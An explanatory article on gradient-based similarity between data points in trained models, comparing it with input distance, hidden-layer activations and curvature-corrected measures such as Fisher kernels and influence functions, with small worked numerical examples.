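# Gradient-based similarity between data points in a trained model, compared with distance in inputs and in weights

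## Three ways to say that two data points are close

Gradient-based similarity measures how alike two data points are for a particular trained model. A data point is a single item used to train or test a model, such as a photograph with its label, a sentence, or a chemical compound with a measured property. The measure compares the changes to the model that would improve its answer on each item, rather than the contents of the items, so the result depends on the model as well as on the items.

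Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, trained a neural network to predict the temperature at which a material becomes a superconductor, using only a list of its elements and their proportions. The inputs for CeCoIn₅ (cerium, cobalt and indium) and YbRh₂Si₂ (ytterbium, rhodium and silicon) have zero overlap because the compounds share no elements. Measured by gradients, however, YbRh₂Si₂ was in the second ring of neighbours around CeCoIn₅, just outside a first ring made up mostly of slightly altered versions of CeCoIn₅. Physicists class both compounds as heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as though they were much heavier than usual, but the training labels did not include this classification. This is one neighbour of one compound, so it illustrates the idea more than it supports it.

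### The vocabulary, on four houses

A model small enough to work out by hand can illustrate most of the terms. Suppose it predicts the price of a house, in thousands of euros, by multiplying the floor area in square metres by one number and adding a second. These two adjustable numbers are its **weights**, or parameters; a large neural network has billions. Training has set them to 2 and 20, so the model predicts a price of 2 × 50 + 20 = 120 for a house of 50 m².

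The **loss** measures how wrong the model is on one data point. Here it is half the squared error. The house sold for 110 and the prediction is 10 too high, so the loss is ½ × 10² = 50. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small.

The **per-example gradient**, written g, is the list of derivatives of that loss, one for each weight. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss on this one data point rises as that weight increases. For the 50 m² house, g is (500, 10). Moving the weights slightly in the direction opposite to g lowers the loss on that house.

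The whole training set has four houses:

| Floor area (m²) | Sale price | Prediction | Loss | Per-example gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 110 | 120 | 50 | (500, 10) |
| 52 | 134 | 124 | 50 | (−520, −10) |
| 96 | 217 | 212 | 12.5 | (−480, −5) |
| 100 | 215 | 220 | 12.5 | (500, 5) |

The four gradients add up to zero because training has finished and no small change to the weights would lower the average loss.

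The raw gradient similarity is the **inner product** of two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the houses of 50 and 100 m², it is 500 × 500 + 10 × 5 = 250,050. The **cosine** is the inner product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths. It lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the gradients' directions. It is above 0.999 for the houses of 50 and 100 m², and below −0.999 for those of 50 and 52 m².

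A **kernel** is a function that takes two data points and returns a similarity, on the condition that the result equals an inner product between some vectors standing for the points. The inner product of two gradients is an example, with the gradient as the vector. Every kernel k comes with a distance:

d² = k(a,a) + k(b,b) − 2k(a,b)

For the houses of 50 and 100 m², the squared distance is 250,100 + 250,025 − 2 × 250,050 = 25, so d = 5, the straight-line distance between (500, 10) and (500, 5). Kaplan and colleagues used this formula for their compounds, rescaled so that long gradients would not dominate. They took gradients of the predicted temperature, not of the loss.

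In the literature, "curvature matrix" is a loose term that covers both the Hessian and the Fisher information. The **Hessian** is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. For the four houses, its entry is 6,105 for the price per square metre and 1 for the base price, so a small change in the first weight raises the loss about six thousand times as much as an equal change in the second. The **Fisher information** plays a similar role for models that output probabilities, measuring how fast those probabilities change as the weights move. For a coin whose only weight is its probability of heads, it is 4 at a probability of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so the same small shift matters far more at 0.99.

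### Inputs, gradients, effects

If we measure closeness by the distance between inputs, the house of 52 m² is the closest to the one of 50 m², and the house of 100 m² is far away. This distance doesn't depend on the model, so every house keeps the same neighbours even if we retrain the model or scramble its weights.

For photographs, input distance is usually computed by comparing pixels one by one. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021; first appeared in 2019) points out that this distance can change greatly when an image shifts or rotates by an amount people barely notice. It also doesn't indicate whether two images show the same kind of object.

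Comparing gradients reverses the order. The house of 100 m² is now 5 away and the house of 52 m² is 1,020 away, because a gradient depends on the model's error as well as the input, and the model errs in opposite directions on the houses of 50 and 52 m².

People sometimes call this second quantity the distance between data points in parameter space. They mean the Euclidean distance between the two points' gradients, not the distance between two trained models. The name can mislead because a data point has no position in parameter space. In the example, the possible weights form a plane, with one axis for the price per square metre and one for the base price. A single house doesn't determine a point on that plane, because infinitely many lines pass through one sale. The house is represented there only by its gradient, an arrow that starts at the trained model's weights and changes if training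 changes those weights.

The third way is to fit the model a little better to one house and measure how its loss on another changes. *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) does this with a single tiny training step. It calls two data points stiff if a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other, and shows that, for small enough steps, this is the same as the two gradients having a positive inner product. So far, the third way seems to add little to the second.

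It adds more once "fit" means something other than one small step. Suppose the 50 m² house counts twice in the training set and the model then refits all the data. The outcomes are quite different:

| Compared with the 50 m² house | 52 m² house | 100 m² house |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs (m²) | 2 | 50 |
| Distance between gradients | 1,020 | 5 |
| Loss after one small step on the 50 m² house | 50 → 52.6 | 12.5 → 10.1 |
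| Loss after refitting with the 50 m² house counted twice | 50 → 88.2 | 12.5 → 13.6 |

The small step lowers all four predictions, which reduces the error for the house of 100 m². A refit also has to fit the other sales, so it lowers the base price from 20 to about 12.9 and raises the price per square metre from 2 to 2.07. The prediction for the largest house ends up slightly higher than before, and slightly worse. The two houses' gradients point in almost exactly the same direction, but by this test the houses are almost unrelated. Curvature-corrected similarity, which places the inverse of the curvature matrix between the two gradients, estimates the effect of the refit without refitting. Its cosine for this pair is −0.06.

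Some researchers measure similarity through changes in the model's prediction rather than its loss. In *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, He and Su (2019) take one training step on one input and measure how much the prediction changes at another. A step on an Egyptian cat should change the prediction for a Persian cat considerably, while a step on a German shepherd should barely change the prediction for a trailer truck. Charpiat and colleagues also prefer predictions because, late in training on badly labelled data, label noise determines the direction of the remaining loss gradient, and they do not want that noise to affect the similarity measure. Someone looking for bad labels, however, would want to keep its effect.

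A fourth common choice is the distance between **hidden-layer activations**, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. To compare two photographs, one runs both through the network and measures the gap between the numbers in, say, the last layer before the output. This takes little computation and depends on the model. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, note that researchers have used such similarities to map the features inside language models and image models. Charpiat and colleagues object that any choice of layer, or of a recipe for combining layers, is arbitrary. In image work, the activations also often come from a standard network that stands in for human perception, so the similarity reflects that network rather than the one under study.

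*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares fourteen similarity measures. Nine apply Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or the inner product to the inputs, the last hidden layer or all hidden layers, and five use gradients, with or without a curvature matrix.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest strand is robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd data points can throw off a calculation. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats influence as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, meaning how fast a computed quantity, such as an average, shifts as the data include slightly more of some value. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposes a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit like the one for the houses. *Characterizations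 of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) describes the practical worry behind this work, that a handful of cases can dominate a regression, so that the fitted model reflects their peculiarities more than any general pattern. This strand studied how strongly one point affected the fit, not whether two points were alike, and its datasets were tiny by later standards.

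Work on similarity between pairs began separately. In 1998 Jaakkola and Haussler, in *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers*, wanted to classify DNA and protein sequences with methods that need a similarity between every two examples, but sequences of varying length have no natural distance. They took a probability model of the sequences, used the gradient of each sequence's log-likelihood as its feature vector, and compared those vectors using the Fisher information. They presented the resulting Fisher kernel as a comparison between examples "induced by the generative model", which is already close to the modern claim.

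Jaakkola and Haussler called the role of the information matrix, the curvature part, "less significant" and left it out of their protein experiment, where the model had several thousand parameters. Twenty years later, Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) reported in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* that dropping the matrix made a significant difference to their own method's performance, and they kept it.

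*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied influence to modern neural networks. It showed how to estimate, without retraining, how a model's loss on a test point would change if one training point counted slightly more. One demonstration compared two classifiers that tell dogs from fish. For the first, a support vector machine that works from pixel distance, a training image's influence faded with its distance from the test image, as expected. For the second, an image-recognition network called Inception with only its top layer retrained, influence was much less related to pixel distance. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise the fish in the test photograph were pictures of dogs. The comparison used only that one test photograph.

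Koh and Liang asked which training data influenced a prediction. Khanna and colleagues recast this in terms of similarity, writing that if two points are close in the space of the Fisher kernel, "then intuitively the model treats them similarly". They illustrated this with 1,200 points in two colours, scattered over a square. For one green point, they found the 40 nearest neighbours by ordinary distance and then by the Fisher kernel of a fitted classifier. The Fisher kernel took account of each point's colour and its gradient under the classifier, which ordinary distance could not. Charpiat and colleagues expressed the same idea by asking how much a change of weights designed to alter the output for one input would alter the output for another.

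To say that points with similar gradients are close for the model is partly a definition, and a definition need not be useful. A theorem that Pedro Domingos published in 2020 gives one reason to take it seriously. It says that the output of a model trained by gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, equals its starting output plus a weighted sum over the training points. Each point's weight depends partly on the similarity between its gradient and that of the new input. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to the randomised training methods used in practice, and concludes that points far apart in Euclidean distance may be close in gradient space, and the reverse. However, the similarity in the original theorem has no curvature correction and accumulates over all of training, whereas most of the measures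 above use only the finished model.

Kaplan and colleagues ran a more direct check on superconductors. Instead of using their network's own predictions, they predicted each compound's transition temperature from those of other compounds, weighted by gradient similarity. The average error was 2.24 kelvin, compared with 2.11 for the network itself and 21.7 when the gradients came from the same network before training. The similarities therefore contained most of what the network had learned about transition temperature, and this information came from training. However, compounds with almost no gradient distance between them could still differ by around 20 kelvin, so even a very small distance does not guarantee similar transition temperatures.

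## What a per-example gradient records, and why it departs from input distance

The gradient for the 50 m² house was (500, 10). The model predicted a price that was 10 too high. It multiplies its first weight by the floor area, 50, and adds its second weight on its own, which is the same as multiplying it by 1. The two entries are therefore 10 × 50 and 10 × 1. In a neural network, the gradient entry for every weight is likewise the number that weight multiplies, times how much the result depends on the value the weight feeds into.

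### Activation times error signal

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds one more weight called the **bias**, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice of function is the **ReLU**, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer receives the results, which are called activations.

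**Backpropagation**, the standard way to compute gradients, works from the output back towards the input. It finds, for each neuron, how fast the output would rise if that neuron's total rose slightly. This rate is the neuron's error signal (the name comes from the usual case, where the calculation starts from an error on a label). For the weight that carries activation aᵢ into neuron j, with bias bⱼ, Charpiat and colleagues write the derivative of the output f as

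∂f/∂w = aᵢ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

where the second factor is the error signal.

A small network shows what this does to similarity. Suppose it reads two thermometers and outputs the gap between them, whichever is warmer. It has two hidden neurons, both with a ReLU. The first computes the first reading minus the second, the other computes the reverse, and the output adds the two. For the readings (5, 4), (1, 0) and (4, 5) the output is 1 every time. The gradients, with each neuron's bias entry last, are:

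| Weights feeding | (5, 4) | (1, 0) | (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | (5, 4, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Second hidden neuron | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 5, 1) |
| Output | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

The inputs (5, 4) and (4, 5) are 1.4 apart, while (5, 4) and (1, 0) are 5.7 apart. Gradient similarity reverses this order. The gradient at (5, 4) has an inner product of 8 with the gradient at (1, 0), a cosine of 0.60, but an inner product of only 1 with the gradient at (4, 5), a cosine of 0.02. The example has no labels or errors, so the reversal comes entirely from how the network computes its output.

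In a fully connected layer, where every activation feeds every neuron, the layer's share of the inner product is the inner product of the activations entering the layer times the inner product of its neurons' error signals. In the first layer, the activation inner product of the readings (5, 4) and (4, 5) is 41, counting the constant 1. These readings switch on different neurons, so the inner product of their error signals is 0, and so is the layer's share. For (5, 4) and (1, 0), the activation inner product is only 6, but the error-signal inner product is 1, so the share is 6. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore add nothing to the inner product if the output depends on them through different neurons.

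Summed over the whole network, the similarity that Charpiat and colleagues obtain is

k(x, x′) = Σ λᵢ(x, x′) aᵢ(x) aᵢ(x′)

The sum runs over all activations, including the inputs. The importance λᵢ is the sum, over the neurons that use activation i, of each neuron's error signal on x times its error signal on x′. A distance between hidden-layer activations can take nearly the same form, but someone has to choose its importances by hand, usually as one fixed number per layer. In the gradient similarity, the importances come from the network and vary from pair to pair.

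Because the inner product is a sum over weights, it also splits by layer. *Select or Project?* (2026) computes and stores a separate inner product for each weight matrix in a language model, then adds these to recover the exact cosine for any subset of layers. This shows which layers a similarity comes from with little computation and without storing full gradients.

### How far one output drags another

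The thermometer example used gradients of the output because Charpiat and colleagues define the similarity of two inputs by how much a weight change meant to alter the output on one also alters the output on the other. Suppose a weight change is meant to alter the output on x by a small amount ε.

Moving the weights by some small vector changes the output on x by the inner product of that vector with the gradient ∇f(x). The shortest vector that produces a change of ε is

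ε ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The same move changes the output on x′ by its inner product with ∇f(x′), which is ε times

∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

If this ratio is near 1, any small adjustment meant to change the network's output at x also changes its output at x′, and in that sense the network barely distinguishes the two.

The ratio is not symmetric. In the house model, the gradient of the prediction is (area, 1). Raising the prediction for the 50 m² house by 1 raises the prediction for the 100 m² house by 2, but raising the larger house's prediction by 1 raises the smaller one's by 0.5. The plain inner product and the cosine are symmetric, and Charpiat and colleagues mostly use the cosine.

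The first of two theorems about this similarity applies to a network with a single output whose last layer is linear, or linear followed by a standard function such as the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1). It states that if ∇f(x) = ∇f(x′), then f(x) = f(x′). For a linear last layer, the gradient for its weights is the list of activations entering it, so equal gradients mean equal activations and therefore equal outputs. A cosine of exactly 1 between the gradients is also enough here, because the derivative for the final bias is 1 on every input, so gradients that share a direction must also have the same length.

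Inputs with the same output need not have similar gradients. The three pairs of thermometer readings all give the output 1, but two of them have almost unrelated gradients. A network can compute the same output in different ways, so Charpiat and colleagues do not simply compare outputs.

The second theorem covers networks that use each weight only once. In these networks, if two inputs have equal gradients, all their *useful activations* are equal too. An activation is useful if changing it slightly would change the output. A neuron's activation is not useful if the ReLU has switched the neuron off, if its outgoing weights are zero, or if its effects cancel out further on. The proof divides a weight's gradient, which is an activation times an error signal, by the bias's gradient, which is the same error signal. This leaves the activation, so every useful activation can be calculated from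 the gradient.

That division also works in the first layer, where the activations are the inputs. So in a fully connected network, two inputs with exactly equal gradients must agree on every input feature that affects the output. Gradient similarity still uses the input, but reweights it separately for each pair according to what the output depends on.

Both theorems are about exact equality, which real data almost never provide. For near matches Charpiat and colleagues give a bound:

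|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ √2 · C · √(1 − cosine)

The constant C depends on the network, so a cosine of 0.95 gives a tighter bound for some networks than for others. The bound limits the gap between predictions, not between true values, so the superconductors with nearly identical gradients and different transition temperatures do not contradict it.

### Weights used in many places

Most modern networks break the assumption behind the second theorem. A **convolutional network**, the classic design for images, slides one small set of weights across the image, so each weight multiplies many activations. Its gradient entry is the sum of activation times error signal over all those positions. Charpiat and colleagues point out that high similarity then implies only that the first-layer activations have similar averages over the image, with each position weighted by its effect on the output.

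Suppose a network multiplies each of three pixels by the same weight w and adds the results. Its gradient with respect to w is the sum of the pixels, so the images (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have identical gradients even though they have no bright pixel in common. Real convolutional networks are less extreme, but weight sharing partly explains why a slight shift of a photograph can change pixel distance a great deal without changing the gradient much. Charpiat and colleagues regard this as a merit, since the similarity reflects any invariance that the designer builds into the network. It also loses information, because the gradient alone doesn't show where in the image the bright pixel was. Language models reuse their weights at every position in a text, so their gradients add up over positions too.

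Theorists call this inner product of output gradients the **neural tangent kernel** and study it mainly for networks with infinitely many neurons per layer, as Charpiat and colleagues note. In that limit, the kernel stays essentially fixed during training, so theorists can analyse training as a much simpler procedure with a fixed similarity between points. In networks of ordinary size, the kernel changes during training. In Kaplan and colleagues' superconductor network, the useful part of the kernel was the part that training had changed.

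### What the loss adds: label and residual

For the houses, output gradients and loss gradients give very different pictures. Any two of the four houses have output gradients with a cosine above 0.999, since (50, 1), (52, 1), (96, 1) and (100, 1) point in nearly the same direction. Their loss gradients point in two opposite directions. The loss gradient is the output gradient times the residual, meaning prediction minus label, so for a model with one output

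g · g′ = r r′ × ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The cosine keeps its size, and its sign flips if one prediction is too high and the other too low.

With several outputs, such as one score per class, every input has one gradient per output. Comparing two inputs then gives a table K of inner products, with one row for each output on x and one column for each output on x′. Charpiat and colleagues normalise this table and average its diagonal to get one number. The loss is a single number however many outputs there are, so its gradients can be compared directly, and g · g′ = rᵀ K r′, where r and r′ are now lists of residuals. K describes how the network couples the two inputs, while the residuals determine the direction in which each input pulls.

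Charpiat and colleagues leave the residuals out, partly because the measure would otherwise depend on the training criterion as well as on the network. Their other reason was label noise, and a short calculation shows why so much of it remains after training. The loss gradients of a fully trained model sum to zero. Multiplying that sum by the output gradient of any one point x gives

Σ rⱼ k(xⱼ, x) = 0

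so the residuals, weighted by similarity to x, cancel out. For the 50 m² house the four terms are 25,010, −26,010, −24,005 and 25,005, which do add up to zero. Training has already removed whatever error similar points had in common, and the residuals that remain are what those points disagree about. If the labels are noisy, that is largely noise. If one label is plainly wrong and the rest are right, it is mostly that one label.

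Classification makes the residual's role easiest to see. **Logistic regression** is a model with a single layer: it multiplies the input by a weight for each class and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with a function called **softmax**. The residual is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. An image labelled cat, which the model calls 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% truck, has the residual (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The gradient for each class's weights is that class's residual times the input, from which Hanawa and colleagues derive an exact factorisation:

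gradient cosine = cos(residuals) × cos(inputs)

The residual is zero or negative at the correct class and zero or positive at every other class. Two points with the same label therefore have a residual cosine of at least zero, while two points with different labels can have a negative one.

With only two classes, the residual cosine is +1 for examples with the same label and −1 for examples with opposite labels. Suppose the same input appears in the dataset twice, with opposite labels. The distance between the inputs is 0, and no measure that uses only the inputs can separate the two copies. Their loss gradients point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, so fitting one copy worsens the fit to the other.

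This result depends on having only two classes. If the same picture appears once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, while the model is certain that it shows a truck, the residuals are (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1), with a cosine of +0.5. The gradients are partly alike for now because both push the model away from "truck", even though the labels disagree.

In a deep network the factorisation still holds exactly for the last layer, with the last hidden activations in place of the input. *Gradient-Matching Coresets for Rehearsal-Based Continual Learning* (2022) writes the last-layer gradient as the residual times those activations and points out that it costs little more than running the network forwards. (The paper prints the residual with the opposite sign, which makes no difference to inner products.)

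*GRACE* (2026), a method for choosing which worked solutions to train a language model on, shows that when layers below the last are included, the exact cosine between the gradients of two stretches of text depends both on the softmax residuals, carried back through the output weights, and on how the final hidden activations respond to all the weights beneath them. Computing the second part would take a separate backward pass for every step of every solution, so *GRACE* uses only the first.

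To see how much of the full cosine comes from the residuals, Hanawa and colleagues compared it with the residual cosine on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each test photograph they drew one training photograph of the same class and one of a different class, and they concluded that the residual cosine is essential in a deep network too. But when they merged the classes into two groups, trained networks on the groups, and looked for neighbours from the same original class, the residual cosine alone did no better than chance. This makes sense because the residual depends only on the probabilities and the label. A frog and a cat that share a label can have identical residuals, so any finer distinction has to come from the activations.

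The residuals and activations that make up the last-layer gradient can also be used to explain a prediction. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) write a network's score on a new input as a weighted sum over the training points. This follows if training penalises the squared size of the last layer's weights, because at the optimum the gradient of the penalty balances the loss gradients, which makes the weights a sum of residuals times activations. Each training point therefore adds to the score its residual times the inner product of its activations with those of the new input.

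### Gradients against Euclidean distance

In a two-class logistic regression with labels +1 and −1, the size of the residual is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. It is one half on the decision boundary. It approaches 0 for a point the model classifies correctly with high confidence, and 1 for a point it misclassifies with high confidence.

This matters for interpreting an experiment by Khanna and colleagues on coloured points in a square, where both coordinates lie between 1 and 2. They trained a logistic regression that predicts green above a line and red below it. They then compared its Fisher kernel with an **RBF kernel**, a similarity that decreases with Euclidean distance. They state in a caption that points exactly on the boundary have zero gradient, and so zero Fisher similarity to every point.

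On the decision boundary, the model's score is zero but the gradient is not. The gradient there is half the input, up to sign, so in this square its length is between 0.7 and 1.4, ignoring any bias. Gradients are close to zero at points the model fits confidently. When the model gives the correct colour a probability of 0.99, the residual is 0.01, fifty times smaller than the 0.5 on the boundary.

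The slip affects only the caption, but it reverses how one would read the picture. The Fisher kernel is an inner product and doesn't divide by gradient length, so other things being equal it favours green points that the model classifies with low confidence or gets wrong over those deep inside the green region. The experiment shows only that the two notions of closeness pick different points, and doesn't test which choice is better.

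Koh and Liang made the comparison with Euclidean distance more exact. If all inputs have the same length, the nearest neighbours of x′ are the points x with the largest inner product x · x′. For logistic regression the influence of one point on another, with the sign set so that positive means helpful, is

y y′ × σ(−y s) × σ(−y′ s′) × xᵀ H⁻¹ x′

Here y and y′ are the labels, s and s′ are the model's scores, σ is the sigmoid, and H is the Hessian. The first factor indicates whether the labels agree. The next two are the sizes of the residuals. Only the last factor compares the inputs, using the inverse Hessian.

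Koh and Liang took handwritten 1s and 7s, chose a test image of a 7, and removed factors from the influence formula one at a time. Without the training point's residual, the formula overestimated the influence of many training images that had almost none because the model already fitted them. Without the curvature matrix, every training 7 came out helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be negative and the labels alone decide the sign. With the full formula, many of the harmful images were 7s. One was so unlike the test image, for this model, that training on it lowered the predicted probability that the test image was a 7.

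These plots use the full formula as the reference, not actual retraining. Koh and Liang separately checked the formula against retraining on all ten digits, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression.

The same formula helps explain why pictures of dogs helped the Inception network recognise a fish. Koh and Liang trained only the network's top layer, using 900 images of each animal, which amounts to logistic regression on the last hidden activations. A dog and a fish have opposite labels, so the first factor is −1, and the dog can help only if the last factor is also negative. Inception's last activations are averages of ReLU outputs, so they cannot be negative. A raw inner product would therefore have made every dog harmful, so the dogs' helpful effect must come from the curvature matrix.

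The support vector machine with an RBF kernel acted as a soft version of nearest neighbours. Fish near the test photograph in pixel space mostly helped its prediction, and nearby dogs mostly harmed it. Both models classified the photograph correctly. Based on the two most helpful images for each model, Koh and Liang judged that Inception had picked up the distinctive features of a clownfish, while the support vector machine had matched images superficially.

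Another experiment in the same paper is probably the most striking evidence that a small step in input space can be a large one for a model. Koh and Liang altered a single training photograph by less than the rounding in an ordinary 8-bit image, then retrained the top layer, aiming to change the network's answer on a chosen test photograph. This worked for 335 of the 591 test photographs that the network had classified correctly, and altering ten training photographs instead of one worked for all but one of the 591. The alterations were under 1% of the average distance from a training image to the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but about as large as the corresponding average when measured in the network's last hidden activations. An attacker has to search for such alterations, using influence as a guide, so they show what is possible but are little evidence about typical pairs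 of photographs.

### Gradients against activations

Much of the departure from pixel distance is already visible in the activations, but comparing activations directly does not always retrieve similar images. Charpiat and colleagues tried this on satellite images, with a network trained to align maps of buildings with the photographs. They retrieved the nearest neighbours of image patches using their own gradient-based measure and a **perceptual loss**, which compares activations in a standard pre-trained network. They report that the perceptual loss "sometimes performs reasonably well, but often not". In the example they print, their measure matched a patch of orderly housing with similar neighbourhoods, while the perceptual loss returned patches that made no sense to them.

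This evidence is thin because it consists of one printed example, with no score. The comparison also changes two things at once, replacing gradients with activations and the network under study with a different one. Their own measure's matches did not always make sense to a human eye. For a suburban patch with scattered houses, it mostly found similar suburbs but also some patches with large buildings.

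*Neural Random Projection* (Savushkin, Benkovich and Golubev, 2020) provides a cleaner test. The three researchers, who worked at the security company Kaspersky, wanted a network trained only to separate spam from legitimate mail to sort the spam into campaigns as well. As a stand-in, they trained a small convolutional network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, then tested whether its internal numbers could identify the digit itself by a vote among the nine nearest training images. They repeated the test on about 100,000 medical check-up records, training a network to distinguish healthy people from sick people and then using its internal numbers to identify the diagnosis: normal, fatty liver, hypertension or both.

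| Basis for finding neighbours | Digit accuracy (%) | Diagnosis score (F1, %) | Numbers per digit | Seconds to encode all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 94.3 | 67.0 | 784 | none |
| Last hidden layer | 25.3 | 69.0 | 32 | 1.6 |
| Output gradient, by cosine | 96.8 | 79.3 | 16,297 | 652 |
| Last hidden layer, redesigned network | 98.2 | 80.8 | 32 | 1.5 |

For the digits, the last hidden layer retained little information beyond whether the digit was even or odd. Identifying the digit from that layer was 25% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing among the five digits of the right parity. The same network's output gradient recovered almost all the missing information, as expected, since it includes the activations of every layer.

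That is also a reason for caution, because the raw pixels already reached 94%, and the gradient contains a weighted summary of them. Its advantage over the last layer may come largely from retaining information about the input. The medical records are better evidence that the weighting itself helps, since the gradient beat the raw input there by 12 points. However, the only activations Savushkin and colleagues compared with gradients were those of the last hidden layer, and they used cosine similarity for the gradients but Euclidean distance for the activations. Their results therefore don't show how well the activations of all layers together would have done.

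A per-example gradient is large, with one number for every weight in the network. It took about four hundred times as long to compute as the last layer, and finding neighbours with it took ten times as long. The gradient also omits features that the network computes but the output doesn't use, because their error signal is zero, though these features remain in the activations. Loss gradients have a further weakness on points that the model fits almost perfectly, because cosine similarity then compares the directions of two tiny vectors.

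The last row of the table comes from a network that Savushkin and colleagues redesigned so that its layers lose less information, mainly by keeping the neurons from duplicating one another. Its last layer did slightly better than the gradient, with a four-hundredth of the computation. This is useful to someone who can train a new network, but it doesn't show which examples an existing network treats as similar, because the redesigned network is a different model and has its own nearest neighbours.

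## Correcting for curvature, and why it departs from plain distance in the weights

Raw gradient similarity gives equal changes in any two weights the same importance, although in the house model a change in the price per square metre affects predictions far more than an equal change in the base price. The curvature correction measures a change in the weights by how much it alters the model's predictions rather than by its length.

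### Fitting one point with the least disturbance

Suppose we want to lower the loss on data point i while disturbing the model's behaviour on all the data as little as possible. Let δ be the change in the weights. If δ is small, the loss on i changes by gᵢᵀδ. We measure the disturbance as ½ δᵀCδ, where C is the curvature matrix. If C is the Hessian of a fully trained model, this is approximately the rise in average training loss. If C is the Fisher information, it is approximately the average **Kullback–Leibler divergence** between the model's old and new predictions, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. We then choose δ to minimise

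½ δᵀCδ + ε gᵢᵀδ

where the small number ε is the extra weight given to point i. At the minimum the derivative, Cδ + εgᵢ, is zero, so

δ = −ε C⁻¹gᵢ

This change of weights alters the loss on another point j by gⱼᵀδ. The loss on j therefore falls by

ε gⱼᵀC⁻¹gᵢ

which is ε times the curvature-corrected similarity. It is symmetric, so fitting i helps j exactly as much as fitting j helps i.

If C is the identity matrix, the disturbance is half the squared length of δ, and the same steps give raw gradient similarity. The raw measure therefore solves the same problem with plain distance in the weights replacing disturbance to the model.

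When C is the Fisher information, δ points along the **natural gradient**. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, derives it as the direction in which a loss falls fastest for a given small change in the model's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ordinary gradient is the direction in which the loss falls fastest for a given small distance moved in the weights.

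The classical influence function, which estimates the effect of a refit, has the same form as curvature-corrected similarity but the opposite sign. Koh and Liang write it as −gⱼᵀH⁻¹gᵢ because they report the change in the loss on j, so a negative value means that point i helps. Removing one of n training points corresponds to ε = −1/n, and counting it twice corresponds to ε = 1/n.

For the four houses, counting the 50 m² house twice means ε = ¼. The formula correctly predicts higher losses on the houses of 52 and 100 m², but it gives 99.8 and 14.1, compared with 88.2 and 13.6 from the refit. It overshoots because counting one of only four sales twice is not a small change.

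Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. Point i has more influence if its gradient lies along a direction in which the rest of the data vary little, because the weights can move far in that direction without raising the loss on the other points. The same size of gradient gives point i little influence if it lies along a direction that strongly affects the loss on many other points.

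The Fisher kernel is this similarity with the Fisher information as C and log-likelihoods in place of losses. Using log-likelihoods reverses the sign of both gradients, so the similarity stays the same.

**Whitening** gives a geometric picture. Multiply every gradient by C^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the curvature matrix, which shrinks it along directions of high curvature and stretches it along directions of low curvature. The ordinary inner product of two whitened gradients is gⱼᵀC⁻¹gᵢ, and the squared distance between them is

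(gᵢ − gⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (gᵢ − gⱼ)

The curvature-corrected distance has the same form as the **Mahalanobis distance**, which measures a difference in each direction relative to how much the data usually vary in that direction. If the correction uses the Fisher information, the result is exactly a Mahalanobis distance between gradients, because the Fisher information is the covariance of the gradients when the labels come from the model's own predictions.

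### Three points and a change of units

Suppose a linear model predicts a weighted sum of two features. Its training set has two points with the input (10, 1) and two with the input (10, −1). In each pair, the prediction is 1 too high for one point and 1 too low for the other. The four gradients cancel, so training has finished. The Hessian is diagonal, with 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second.

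Let A be the point at (10, 1) whose prediction is too high, and B the corresponding point at (10, −1). Let D be a new point at (1, 1), whose prediction is also 1 too high. All three residuals are 1, so each gradient equals its input. The raw inner product of A and B is 10 × 10 − 1 × 1 = 99, which gives a cosine of 99/101. Dividing each term by the curvature gives a corrected inner product of 100/100 − 1/1 = 0.

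Dividing the first feature by 10, as if converting millimetres to centimetres, makes the trained first weight ten times as large. Every prediction stays the same, and both curvatures become 1.

| Compared with A | B | D | B, new units | D, new units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Raw gradient cosine | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Curvature-corrected cosine | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
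| Distance between whitened gradients | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 |

Switching from the old units to the new ones changes A's nearest neighbour from B to D, whether similarity is measured with the inputs or the raw gradients. The corrected measures give the same result in both sets of units.

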